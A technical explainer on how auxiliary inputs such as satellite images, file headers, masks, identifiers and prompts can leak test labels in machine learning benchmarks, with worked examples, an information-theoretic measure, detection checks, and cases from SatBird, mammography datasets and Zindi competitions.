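# When auxiliary inputs give away a benchmark's test labels: how dataset errors cause it, how to detect it, and how to rebuild the benchmark

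## What a test set measures, and how an extra input can spoil it

A machine learning benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed task and scoring method that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks give the model an extra input beyond the data it should use to solve the task, such as a satellite image of a place, a file header, a mask or a prompt. This input can reveal the answer if the people who assembled the dataset treated positive and negative examples differently. A model can then score well without learning the task, and someone who reads only the score may not notice the problem.

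### Training, validation and test sets

A supervised model learns from examples that pair an input with the correct answer, called the label. Dataset builders usually divide the examples into three parts. A training algorithm adjusts the model on the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as a small network and a large one. They hold back the test set until the end, then score the finished model on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a benchmark: a learning problem that defines what the model has to predict, a standard dataset with a training and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score.

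The score is an average over the n test examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. Users care about the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over all examples the same source could supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka name three conditions under which the test score is a sound estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The examples must also be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

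All three conditions concern the source of the test examples, not the forests, hospitals or roads where the model will be used. Claims about performance there need what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. An extra input that reveals the label can leave the three statistical conditions intact, in which case the test score accurately measures the model's performance on a population that exists only inside the dataset.

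### Main input and auxiliary input

Suppose a model has to predict whether a bird species occurs at a site. Its main input, the part of the example from which it should solve the task, is the local climate, given as temperature and rainfall over the year. It also receives a satellite image of the surroundings as an auxiliary input. Auxiliary inputs are anything else the model receives with an example, including coordinates, identifiers and file properties. The label comes from survey records, in which observers either found the species at the site or looked and did not find it.

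The image can help by showing differences in habitat. Of two sites with the same climate, one may be a reed bed and the other a car park. The image can also help through an artefact, a feature of the data that comes from how the team made the dataset and has nothing to do with birds. For example, the team might have downloaded the images of the presence sites in one year and those of the absence sites two years later, after the provider had changed its colour processing. A faint tint would then separate presences from absences in the training, validation and test sets alike.

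*SatBird* (Teng, Elmustafa and colleagues, 2023) is a real benchmark with these components, covering 670 species at 122,593 birdwatching sites in the United States in summer. The label for each species is its encounter rate, the share of complete checklists from a site that report it. Which input is main and which is auxiliary depends on the task. In SatBird, the satellite image is the main input, and climate and soil data are an optional auxiliary input. For a site where observers had recorded k species, the score is the percentage of the model's k most likely species that were among those recorded. Predicting each species' average encounter rate, with no information about the site, scored 44.8. The colour image alone scored 54.5, climate and soil data without the image scored 63.8, and all three together scored 66.9.

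The final gain of 3.1 points is hard to interpret. The climate-and-soil figure comes from regression trees and the combined figure from a neural network, so part of the gain may come from the change of model. The gain would also look the same whether the model used reed beds or a tint in the images. SatBird's procedure makes such a tint unlikely, because the team chose summer images for all sites from the same two months of 2022 and applied the same cloud-cover rules. These details are still worth checking because later work inherits them. *CISO* (2025), a method that predicts some species from sightings of others, reused SatBird's training, validation and test sets unchanged. Some released images are also faulty. In April 2024 Teng and colleagues corrected some satellite images in the Kenyan part of SatBird, which now has 9,763 locations, compared with 9,975 in the original paper.

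### Leakage and shortcuts

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) emphasises its origin, a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how the data are collected, sampled or pre-processed. For a benchmark, both definitions mean roughly that leakage is information about the label that reaches the model but would not be available in real use.

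Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted the errors into eight types. The type that matters most for auxiliary inputs is the illegitimate feature. Their example is a study that tried to predict high blood pressure using the patient's use of blood-pressure drugs as one of the model's inputs. A doctor who knows the patient takes these drugs does not need the prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this type, because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular problem.

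The meaning of "leakage" varies. The engineers in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) mostly used the word in a narrower sense, to mean having the same or very similar data in the training and evaluation sets. *Optimizing Image Capture for Computer Vision-Powered Taxonomic Identification and Trait Recognition* (East, Campolongo and colleagues, 2025), which advises on photographing museum specimens, applies it both to poor separation of the sets and to models that learn from backgrounds and other features that do not generalise.

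Many researchers would call the reliance on backgrounds a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance on pictures where position no longer matched shape.

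Leakage is a fault in the data, while a shortcut is a rule that a model has learned. A model that learns to use the tint has learned a shortcut from a leak. But a model may fail to use a leak, for instance because the tint is too faint to detect, and it may learn a shortcut from data that nobody mishandled. Cows mostly stand on grass, for example, and a network that has learned to detect grass instead of cows will fail on a cow at the beach. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that already exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing in front of water, from correlations induced by sampling, such as a signature appearing on pictures of one class of bird. Only the induced kind is leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense.

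A fall in performance after deployment does not prove that a model used a shortcut, because conditions may have changed. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes such domain shift, which degrades any model, from the selective failure of models that relied on a cue that is no longer present.

### Three faults that people call overfitting the test set

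One is repeated tuning. The University of Cambridge's teaching page *Dataset splitting* describes a hypothetical researcher whose method scores 64% on 100 test items, against 68% for an existing method, and who then thinks of a setting to change. One standard error at that accuracy and sample size is nearly five percentage points, so a few more attempts on the same items may well produce a lead by luck. Competitions create the same risk on a large scale because teams can submit repeatedly against one fixed holdout set, the problem that motivated Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015). In practice, the damage seems to be limited. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle competitions when it compared public rankings with final rankings, which the organisers based on a separate test set used only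 once.

People also say "overfitting" when a model has memorised test items it saw in training. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of software engineering benchmarks, counts both exact copies and items with the same meaning. Reusing old material raises the risk, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect on eight tabular datasets by copying a fifth of the test items, labels included, into the training set. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. The copying raised AUC by 1.52 percentage points on average, and by 2.55 for random forests, which can isolate individual examples.

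Auxiliary inputs cause a different fault, in which the training and test data share an artefact and the model learns it. This can happen even if nobody has looked at the test set and no item occurs twice, so keeping the test set sealed and using it only once does not help. Nor does a new test set made by the same team with the same procedure, because the new images will contain the artefact too. In the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network can solve the ordinary test set using position, number of white pixels or shape, so we cannot tell from a high score which rule it has learned.

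Sharma's figures can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because the experiment excludes features that stand in for the label. Sharma warns that real leakage, including labels encoded in operational fields, can inflate scores far more than the controlled cases did.

### A formal statement

The field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes. For auxiliary inputs, information theory offers a workable one. Let C be the main input, A the auxiliary input and Y the label. The conditional mutual information

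I(Y; A | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, A)

is the amount by which A reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has C. H stands for entropy, the measure of uncertainty, and its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. The comparison that matters is between the benchmark and the setting in which people will use the model:

excess = I_benchmark(Y; A | C) − I_use(Y; A | C)

A positive excess is information that the construction of the dataset added.

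Suppose the species lives at half of the sites that share a particular climate, so that climate alone leaves one bit of uncertainty. Half of these sites are wetland, and the species occurs at 80% of the wetland sites and 20% of the others. An image that shows whether a site is wetland lowers the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so it legitimately contributes 0.28 bits. In a benchmark with the tint, the image reveals the label and contributes the whole bit, an excess of 0.72 bits. Conditioning on C is necessary because an image that reveals only the climate will predict the species quite well but add nothing to the climate data the model already has.

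Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use a stricter version. They call part of an input spurious if, given the core part, it carries information about the target in training but none in deployment, which amounts to setting I_use to zero. Their models predict how likely one optimisation algorithm is to beat another on a given mathematical function, from numerical features of that function. In one experiment both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order changes many of the features but leaves the algorithms' performance unchanged. A model with all the features reached an R² (the share of variation the predictions explain) of 0.85 on the original test functions and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that the stretching does not affect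 scored 0.45 on both, so the additional features raised R² by 0.40 on the original functions but lowered it by 0.22 on the stretched ones.

The excess is an imperfect measure. It depends on the balance of labels, because the uncertainty to remove is one bit when presences and absences are equally common but only 0.29 bits if the species actually occupies one site in twenty. A fair comparison therefore holds the balance fixed. The excess can also be zero while the model fails badly, if a cue is associated with presence in the benchmark and equally strongly with absence in the field. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies models that turn instructions and images into actions, tests for reliance on such cues by swapping them, so that each task appears with its own visual cue in training and with another task's cue in the test. The greatest difficulty is that I_use is seldom known,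 since measuring it requires labelled data from real use. Researchers instead rely on indirect evidence, such as the score of a model that receives only the auxiliary input.

### Would the input exist before anyone knew the label?

Most people who review a benchmark will not compute an entropy, but they can ask whether each auxiliary input would exist, in the same form, before anyone knew the label. UCSB Library's *Data leakage* defines leakage as the mistaken use in training of information that would not be available at prediction time, and the question follows from that definition. A record of blood-pressure drugs fails this check when the task is to diagnose new patients, because the prescription follows the diagnosis. A satellite image passes, because it exists whether or not anyone has counted the birds below. The tinted image fails, because its colours depended on what the survey had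 found.

Coordinates are the hard case. Every site has them before any survey, so they pass, provided that the surveyors recorded presences and absences with the same precision. Whether a model should receive them still depends on its purpose. A conservation agency may want to fill the gaps in a map of a country that birdwatchers have already covered well. Coordinates are a legitimate predictor there. Teng and colleagues give the example of the eastern and western wood pewee, two birds that share a habitat and live in different regions, so that a model without geographical information might predict both at the same site. (Coordinates did not improve their own results: when they added latitude and longitude as inputs, performance fell.)

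Suppose the agency instead wants to know which habitats a species needs, or where it would live in a country with no surveys. A model with coordinates can succeed on the benchmark by storing that the species occurs at neighbouring training sites, but the unsurveyed country has no such sites. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's rule, which covers both cases, dependence between training and test samples is leakage unless the scientific claim is about a distribution with the same dependence. In the formal statement, I_benchmark is the same for both purposes because the dataset is the same, but I_use differs. The excess may therefore be close to zero for filling gaps and large for the new country.

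Nobody can judge an auxiliary input until the benchmark's builders have written down what the model is for. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the preprint of their survey, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) say researchers must argue that every feature is legitimate for the claim they are making. One argument may cover a group of features, such as a person's entire location history.

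## How steps in building a dataset put the label into the auxiliary input

In the imagined bird benchmark, the label leaked into the images because the team downloaded presences and absences at different times. A typical team chooses its examples, fetches an auxiliary input for each, crops and fills the images, merges sources, writes out the files and, for some models, adds a prompt. The label can leak in at any of these stages, and a simple check at that stage would usually detect it.

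### Choosing the negative examples

Positive examples usually come from observations, such as a botanist finding an orchid or a laboratory showing that a molecule kills bacteria. Few people publish negative results, so the team building the dataset often has to create negative examples by some other method. Any input whose values depend on which method produced the example then predicts the label.

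Peptides, short chains of amino acids that chemists test as drugs, are a simple case. In *PepBenchmark*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two usual sources of negatives: random sequences, and peptides from a dataset on some other activity. Either kind can differ from the positives in length or electric charge, and a model can score well using those differences alone. Zhang and colleagues first remove peptides from closely related tasks, since antimicrobial peptides often act against cancer too, and those that do would be false negatives in a cancer dataset. They then sample negatives that match the positives on features such as length and charge. *ImmSET* (2026), on a model that predicts which targets an immune receptor recognises, gives a similar warning about using healthy people's receptors as negatives.

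Ecologists have this problem because most species records come from volunteers, who report what they saw and rarely what they looked for but didn't find. *SAGE* (Arens, van Tiel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for 5,771 plant species, reports that fewer than 7% of the 5 km grid cells on Earth contain any records, and that records become sparser farther from roads. To make up for the missing absences, ecologists use pseudo-absences, places that they treat as absences although nobody may have searched them. If they scatter these evenly over the map, most will land where few volunteers go. A satellite image with a road in it will then suggest a presence, even for a plant that grows equally well far from roads.

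*Species Distribution Models for Crop Pollination* measured this effect in Great Britain. Models that had to distinguish places with a record of any crop pollinator from the general background had an average AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.543 when random points replaced the records. Part of the gap may be real ecology, because pollinators as a group avoid some habitats. The rest comes from where people go to record pollinators, and this bias would also affect a model of any single pollinator.

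A model can score high even when the dataset has this fault. When *Mapping Species Distributions with MAXENT Using a Geographically Biased Sample* deliberately added geographical bias to presence records, AUC fell by less than 2% on average and stayed above 0.8 or 0.9 in almost every model. A team therefore has to look for the fault directly, by training a small classifier to separate positives from negatives using features that should not matter, such as sequence length or distance to the nearest road.

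Ecologists have several ways to make the two rules more alike. *Contemporary Anopheles vector species distribution in Scotland* places more pseudo-absences where sampling seems to have been heavier. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Location Encoding Methods for Species Distribution Modelling* (2026) takes its test absences from map cells of about 36 km² with at least two observations of other species in the same group, which suggests that someone had looked there. The strongest protection is a test set in which a single visit supplies both kinds of label. Arens and colleagues train on volunteer records but test on 53,336 vegetation plots. They discard plots without a complete species list, so an absence means that a surveyor listed the plants in the plot and did not include that species. *On the selection and effectiveness of pseudo-absences for species distribution modeling* (2024) uses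 the same division in an older benchmark of 226 species.

### Fetching the auxiliary input

Dataset builders tend to spend more money and attention on positive examples. A team that has found a rare newt in 200 ponds may buy high-resolution images of those ponds and use a free, coarser archive for the other ponds. The image resolution then gives away the label. Missing inputs can also give it away, because a model can learn that a blank image means the newt is absent.

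Before training, the team can tabulate the label against everything recorded during the download: provider, date, resolution, cloud cover, file size, and whether the request failed. If the classes differ in any of these, that is a reason to stop and find out why.

The published pipeline of SatBird, the benchmark of bird encounter rates, uses such rules. For each birdwatching site, or hotspot, Teng and colleagues took the least cloudy satellite image with at most 10% cloud. If no image qualified, they combined images with up to 25% cloud by taking the median values. They dropped hotspots that still had no usable image.

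Using median composites for some hotspots and single images for others is not in itself leakage, although a composite may well look smoother and a network might be able to tell the two apart. Whether a hotspot got a composite depended on the weather, so composites will be more common in cloudy places, and anyone who applies the same procedure to an unsurveyed region will get them in similar places. The benchmark also uses the same image of a hotspot for every species, and only some of those species occur there, so the label of a single species could hardly have influenced the download.

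The period from which images are chosen also affects how much the image year can vary between sites. Teng, Elmustafa and colleagues (2023) chose among June images from 2016 to 2020 for an earlier version of the dataset, described in *Bird Distribution Modelling Using Remote Sensing and Citizen Science Data*. The released summer dataset uses a two-month window, so the year can vary less.

### A constructed example with 1,000 sites

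In a hypothetical example, a test set has 1,000 sites, and the species lives at 200 of them. The team obtained sharp images of 190 of those 200 sites and of 40 of the 800 sites where the species is absent. The other images are blurred.

| | Sharp image | Blurred image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species present | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Species absent | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

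Consider the rule "sharp means present", which makes no use of anything the image shows. Its scores follow from the table:

- Accuracy, the share of sites it gets right, is (190 + 760) / 1,000 = 95%. Calling every site an absence would give 80%.
- Precision, the share of its predicted presences that are real, is 190 / 230 = 82.6%.
- Recall, the share of real presences that it finds, is 190 / 200 = 95%.
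- F1, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 190 / (2 × 190 + 40 + 10) = 380 / 430 = 88.4%.

The AUC is the probability that the rule ranks a randomly drawn presence above a randomly drawn absence, with ties counting half. The presence is sharp and the absence blurred with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the rule ranks these pairs correctly. Both images are sharp or both are blurred with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and these pairs are ties. The AUC is therefore 0.9025 + 0.095/2 = 0.95. For any rule with only two outputs, the AUC can be computed more quickly as the average of the share of presences it calls present and the share of absences it calls absent.

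Entropy shows how much of the label the sharpness contains. Before anyone looks at an image, the uncertainty about the label is

H(Y) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits.

Among the sharp images, 190 of 230 are presences, which leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty. Among the blurred ones, 10 of 770 are presences, which leaves 0.10 bits. Weighted by the number of images, the remaining uncertainty is

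H(Y | sharpness) = 0.23 × 0.67 + 0.77 × 0.10 = 0.23 bits.

Sharpness thus supplies 0.72 − 0.23 = 0.49 bits, about two thirds of the label's entropy. The calculation leaves out the main input. If sharpness depends only on the label, a model that already has useful climate data gains somewhat less from sharpness.

Now suppose that a user has sharp imagery of all 1,000 sites, and that the sites and their birds are unchanged. Sharpness no longer distinguishes presences from absences, so the rule predicts a presence at every site. Accuracy falls to 20%, and the AUC is 0.5 because every pair of a presence and an absence is tied.

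### Cropping around the annotation

Annotators often mark an object with a point or an outline, and the team crops the picture around it. A negative example has no object to centre on, so the team crops at random or keeps the whole picture. The position, size and shape of the crop therefore depend on the label.

*BATIS* (Villeneuve, Akera and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that builds on SatBird, does this step without using the label. Its code takes a hotspot's coordinates from eBird, the database of the volunteers' records, and extracts the satellite image and climate data for a box of about 5 km² centred on them. It then cuts out the middle 64 × 64 pixels, a square 640 metres on each side. The crop has the same centre and size whichever birds people have seen at the hotspot. Similar code would leak the label if it centred presences on the nest and absences on the middle of a grid square.

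Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, found a very strong link between image size and label in KAU-BCMD, a public collection of mammograms. In the first copy they examined, the 1,865 images that radiologists had rated negative came in three sizes, and none of the 126 rated suspicious had any of those sizes. A classifier given only width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio separated the groups with an AUC of 1.0 in this copy, and of 0.979 on average in a public archive of the same collection. Both groups show the whole breast, so the size difference does not come from using close-ups of lesions for the suspicious images. Separate cropping or export procedures would produce such a pattern, but Toufah and colleagues did not observe how the files were made.

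Their check takes little computation because it reads only the file header. Fitting the classifier takes seconds for about 2,000 images. They halt a study whenever a check's result exceeds 0.60, a limit they set in writing before applying the checks to a second mammogram collection. The limit is a screening rule and has no associated error rate.

Many teams resize every image to a common format before training, but this did not remove the problem in KAU-BCMD. After resizing to 224 × 224 pixels, four simple measures of texture still reached an AUC of 0.847 in the public archive. Toufah and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that resizing cannot erase differences in how the two groups of images were processed earlier. An image that was originally 3,584 pixels high will probably keep a different texture from one that was originally 578 pixels high.

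### Masks, outlines and no-data areas

Suppose surveyors map stands of an invasive shrub by walking around each one with a GPS receiver, and use square plots as controls. If the team clips the satellite image to each plot and fills the outside with black, the shape of the clipped area distinguishes an irregular stand from a square control. If the task is to draw the stand's boundary, the edge of the black area is the answer. To detect this leak, the team can replace every pixel with 1 if it holds data and 0 if it does not, then test whether a classifier trained on the result can predict the label.

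SatBird's size filter and cropping keep such edges out of the input. Teng and colleagues retained only images more than 128 pixels high and wide, and gave their models the central 64 × 64 pixels. If the hotspot is in the middle of the image, at least 32 pixels, or 320 metres, separate the crop from the image's edge.

Filling gaps with estimated values is also safe only if the formula doesn't use the label. In BATIS, the climate data have one value per kilometre and the satellite image has one per 10 metres, so the code interpolates the climate data to match, using the same formula at every hotspot. If a team instead filled missing rainfall values with the average for presences at presence sites and the average for absences at absence sites, the filled values would reveal the label. Comparing filled and measured values within each class would expose the error, because the filled values would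 be identical within each class and differ between classes.

### Pooling sources

Teams often take positives from one collection and negatives from another. Each collection has its own file format, resolution and processing, all of which become clues to the label. For example, *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets for detecting AI-generated images. The natural photographs were almost all JPEGs, which lose detail in compression, and they usually varied in size. The generated images were PNGs, which lose none, in one or a few fixed sizes. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) also warns that this difference can significantly alter a detector's results.

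Grommelt and colleagues tested whether a detector had learned to associate JPEG compression with natural images. They compressed natural photographs in PNG format as well as generated images, because a drop in detection of generated images could also mean that compression destroys the generator's traces. Natural photographs contain no such traces. For a detector trained on one part of the GenImage dataset, compression alone raised the share of these photographs classified as natural from 80.5% to 94.8% with light JPEG compression, and to 100% with heavy compression.

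Pooling can also leak the label when every source contains both classes, if the proportions differ. CMMD, a Chinese mammography database, has two parts. Toufah and colleagues counted 563 malignant and 544 benign breasts in the first, and 753 malignant and 12 benign in the second. Predicting malignant for the second part and benign for the first correctly classifies 753 of the 1,316 malignant cases and 544 of the 556 benign ones. By the averaging method above, the AUC is (0.572 + 0.978) / 2 = 0.775. CMMD's developers had documented the two parts, but merging them without accounting for the difference still leaks the label. All images in CMMD have the same dimensions, so the size check that revealed the leak in KAU-BCMD gives an AUC of exactly 0.5 here. The check for pooling is to use the source name as the only feature.

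Both bird benchmarks take their climate data for the United States from version 1.4 of the WorldClim maps and their data for Kenya from version 2.1. This difference does no harm as long as the regions stay separate. If someone merged the countries to train a single model, a small offset in the climate data might identify the country, and with it the list of possible birds. As with coordinates, whether a model should have that information depends on its purpose.

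### Row order and identifiers

Datasets often keep the order in which records were entered, for example all the positives first and then the negatives. Shuffling the examples into training and test sets doesn't remove this pattern if each example keeps its original number. Test record 412 may fall between training records 411 and 413, both positive, and a classifier that receives the number can use it to guess the label correctly. This has happened in machine learning competitions. You can find the pattern by plotting the label against row number or by training a classifier on row number alone.

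The first part of CMMD, in which about half the cases are malignant, passed the planned checks, with an AUC of 0.50 for image size and 0.58 for texture. Toufah and colleagues later checked the serial number in the patient identifier, which alone reached an AUC of 0.993 on the test set. When they sorted the cases by this number and divided them into ten equal groups, three consecutive groups contained no malignant cases and the last two contained almost only malignant ones. The same check on another collection, CBIS-DDSM, gave values close to chance. They conclude that passing the checks does not prove a dataset is free of leaks, because checks find only the leaks that somebody thought to look for.

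The direct danger is to models that receive a table with an identifier column, a file name or a time stamp. A model that receives only the pixels cannot read a serial number, but it could still benefit if the images changed along the sequence, for instance because the hospital replaced a scanner. Toufah and colleagues did not test for this.

### Prompts and other inputs made from the annotation

Some models need a prompt, such as a box around the object they should outline. Drawing thousands of boxes by hand is slow, so teams compute them from the same annotated outlines they later use to score the model's answer. The computed box touches the object on all four sides, so it is tighter than most users would draw. *BREPS* (2026) compared such boxes with hand-drawn ones and found that the tight boxes overestimate performance in real use. Text prompts can also reveal an object's extent. *Counterfactual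 Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) examined medical captions in which a size word came from the scoring mask. A builder can catch the fault by tracing each prompt to its source and asking whether a user without the annotation could have supplied it.

An input and a label may also share a source without one being computed from the other. Birds occasionally turn up far outside their normal range, so Teng and colleagues set the encounter rate of a species to zero wherever eBird's range map excludes it. They also offered the same maps as an optional auxiliary input, which sets the model's prediction to zero in those places, so prediction and target always agree there. The maps cover places without surveys, so a user would have them as well. They made almost no difference to the summer results, which were 66.7 with the maps and 66.6 without on the score that compares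 the most likely species with those recorded. A builder who finds such an overlap can also compare results with and without the shared input.

### How a model comes to use the artefact

Models usually learn to use the artefact from the training data, which contain it too. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors. In the constructed example, a model that responds to sharpness makes few errors, and blur is easier to detect than a reed bed.

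A second route is feedback from a leaderboard. Suppose that in the 1,000-site example all the training images are sharp, and only the test set has the artefact. A contestant who notices the blur can submit a file marking every sharp test image as a presence, and the leaderboard will return a score of 95%. A team can also exploit the blur unintentionally. If it tries many versions of a model, some will by chance give higher probabilities to sharp images, and by keeping the version that scores best, the team will tend to keep one of those.

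The third route requires contestants to have the unlabelled test inputs while they are still training. Some methods use a model's own predictions on these inputs as additional training labels. In the example of the 1,000 sites, suppose a model trained only on sharp images recognises 70% of presences and 70% of absences, regardless of blur. Among the 230 sharp images, it will mark 0.7 × 190 + 0.3 × 40 = 145 as presences, or 63%. Among the 770 blurred ones, it will mark 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 760 = 235, or 31%. The predicted labels are therefore associated with sharpness, and a model trained on them in a second round can learn to use sharpness to predict the label.

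A model cannot learn to use an artefact that exists only in the test set if its developers have neither leaderboard feedback nor access to the test inputs. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Location Encoding Methods for Species Distribution Modelling* may contain such an artefact. Its test absences are the exact centres of map cells, while its training pseudo-absences in the United Kingdom and California are random points. If the test presences keep their recorded coordinates, a model could in principle recognise absences by their position in the cell, but it would not learn to do so from the training data.

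Blur can still change a model's AUC even if the model has learned nothing about blur. A model that needs fine detail to recognise a reed bed may give low probabilities to all blurred images. Most blurred images in the constructed example are absences, so the model's AUC would rise. If it gave them high probabilities, its AUC would fall.

The way to look for an artefact also depends on where it is. A classifier trained on the auxiliary inputs of the training set and tested on those of the test set will detect an artefact that is in both. If the artefact is only in the test set, this classifier scores about 0.5 and the benchmark seems sound. The builder, who has the test labels, should therefore also train the classifier on some of the test examples and score it on the others.

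## Recorded cases in ecology and satellite mapping

The best-documented leaks in ecology and satellite mapping come from competitions, where hundreds of people search the same files for anything that raises their score and often discuss their findings in public. Research benchmarks get less scrutiny. Nobody seems to have reported a published benchmark whose satellite images, tile coverage or masks revealed the test labels, although such faults may well exist. Teng and colleagues replaced faulty images in the Kenyan part of SatBird but did not mention any link between the faults and the birds.

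The closest case is a suspected leak through AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that condenses satellite and other data about a place into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ecologists can give a species model this embedding in place of a satellite image. AlphaEarth's training data included species records from GBIF, a global database of sightings. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Location Encoding Methods for Species Distribution Modelling* warns that these may have included records of the species in the paper's own test, which could explain part of AlphaEarth's results. The embedding of a test site might then reflect what observers had found there, even if the species model never received those records. Measuring the effect would require retraining AlphaEarth without the species records and comparing the scores.

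### Row order in two mapping competitions

In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union ran a competition on Zindi, a data science platform, to find farmland under plastic covers using satellite data. Six days before it closed, an entrant reported in *Data Leakage in Test set* (2024) that the test set's identifiers were sequential. The samples from each location were still in order of class, so the entrant only had to find where one class ended and the next began to get a perfect score.

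Someone in the same discussion put a realistic target at about 0.989, assuming 15 to 20 wrong labels and some samples spoiled by clouds. On that estimate, the leak added little more than 0.01 to a good model's score. The perfect score is still evidence of the leak, because a model that recognises plastic correctly would be marked wrong on mislabelled samples, while a rule based on row order reproduces the wrong labels.

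Amy Bray of Zindi apologised the same day, said that Zindi had raised the problem with the host, and asked entrants not to exploit it. Zindi did not repair the test set before the competition closed. The day after, an entrant wrote that some people seemed to have submitted leaked solutions anyway.

The fault recurred in June 2026, when ITU and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization asked Zindi's users to identify fish ponds from a year of satellite observations. One day after the competition started, BigZ pointed out in *Critical Data Leakage* (2026) that the training file listed 570 samples without ponds, followed by 393 with ponds. BigZ suspected that the organisers had sorted the data by label before splitting them, which would have left the test file sorted by label too.

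BigZ could not see the test labels, so BigZ had to use the features as evidence. For each feature, BigZ calculated the correlation with the label in the training file and with the row number in the test file. If the test file runs from non-ponds to ponds, a feature that is higher for ponds will tend to rise down the file, and one that is lower will tend to fall. The two lists of correlations should therefore be similar, and the correlation between them was 0.911.

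The figure alone is weaker evidence than BigZ suggested by calling it statistical proof. Satellite measurements from neighbouring months usually rise and fall together, so the features are far from independent, and even a shuffled file could sometimes produce two similar lists. Shuffling the test rows many times and recalculating the figure would show how often that happens. The leaderboard provided stronger evidence, because submissions that used row order alone could get perfect scores.

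The competition had two metrics, AUC and F1. For AUC, an entrant could submit each row's number divided by the total number of rows as the probability of a pond. Every pond then ranked above every non-pond, which gives an AUC of 1. F1 needs yes-or-no predictions, and BigZ gave the dividing point, with no pond in the first 515 rows and a pond in every row after that. *High Alert* (2026) reports that about 19 people had perfect scores by 14 June.

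Another entrant confirmed the finding and proposed that Zindi shuffle the test rows and re-score the existing submissions. Shuffling would not have worked if Zindi matched predictions to labels by identifier, because a perfect submission would have kept its score. New identifiers would not have helped much either, because anyone who had kept the old file could have matched its rows to the new ones by their satellite values.

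The organisers took two weeks to respond. After Koleshjr (2026) complained on 23 June in *This level of silence is not acceptable*, a Zindi representative, meganomaly, apologised and explained that Zindi had been waiting for additional data. Two days later, meganomaly (2026) announced new test data and a new leaderboard in *Challenge Update*. Zindi moved the old test samples and their labels into the training set and removed the coordinates, which one entrant had accused others of using to get perfect scores.

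The organisers changed the task at the same time. Each new test sample covers only four to six consecutive months, with −9999 in place of the others, so that models cannot rely on how ponds look in summer. The share of ponds in the test set may also be higher than the 40% in the training set. Scores from before and after the repair are therefore not comparable. The −9999 values also need checking, because they would leak the label if the choice of months differed between ponds and non-ponds.

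### Frog records that entrants could look up

Nobody defended the use of row numbers, since they have nothing to do with ponds. There was more disagreement about using coordinates in Zindi's *EY Biodiversity Challenge* (2026), sponsored by the professional services firm EY. Entrants had to predict whether frogs were present at locations in south-eastern Australia. The presence records came from FrogID, a project in which volunteers record frog calls on their phones and experts identify the species. The only permitted predictors came from TerraClimate, a set of monthly climate maps.

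Entrants received the coordinates of each place so they could look up its climate. The rules forbade using the coordinates as model inputs, on the grounds that the resulting model would not apply to other regions. The metric was F1.

On 23 April, four weeks after the start, Koleshjr (2026), in *0.99 Scores… Are We Missing Something?*, asked how so many submissions had reached about 0.99. One entrant, marching_learning, reported a "true score" of around 0.92, and another, MICADEE, reported 0.9475 without coordinates. Some participants blamed the gap on errors in cross-validation, which involves repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Others suspected that people were using coordinates as inputs, or that the answers were available from the website of the organisation that collected the data.

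The entrants also disagreed about how much coordinates helped. Two reported that coordinates improved their models only slightly, while another insisted that nobody could reach 0.99 without them. Both claims can be true. A model given coordinates can learn that frogs are more common in some areas, but a person can also use the coordinates to look for a frog record at the same point in a public database and copy the answer.

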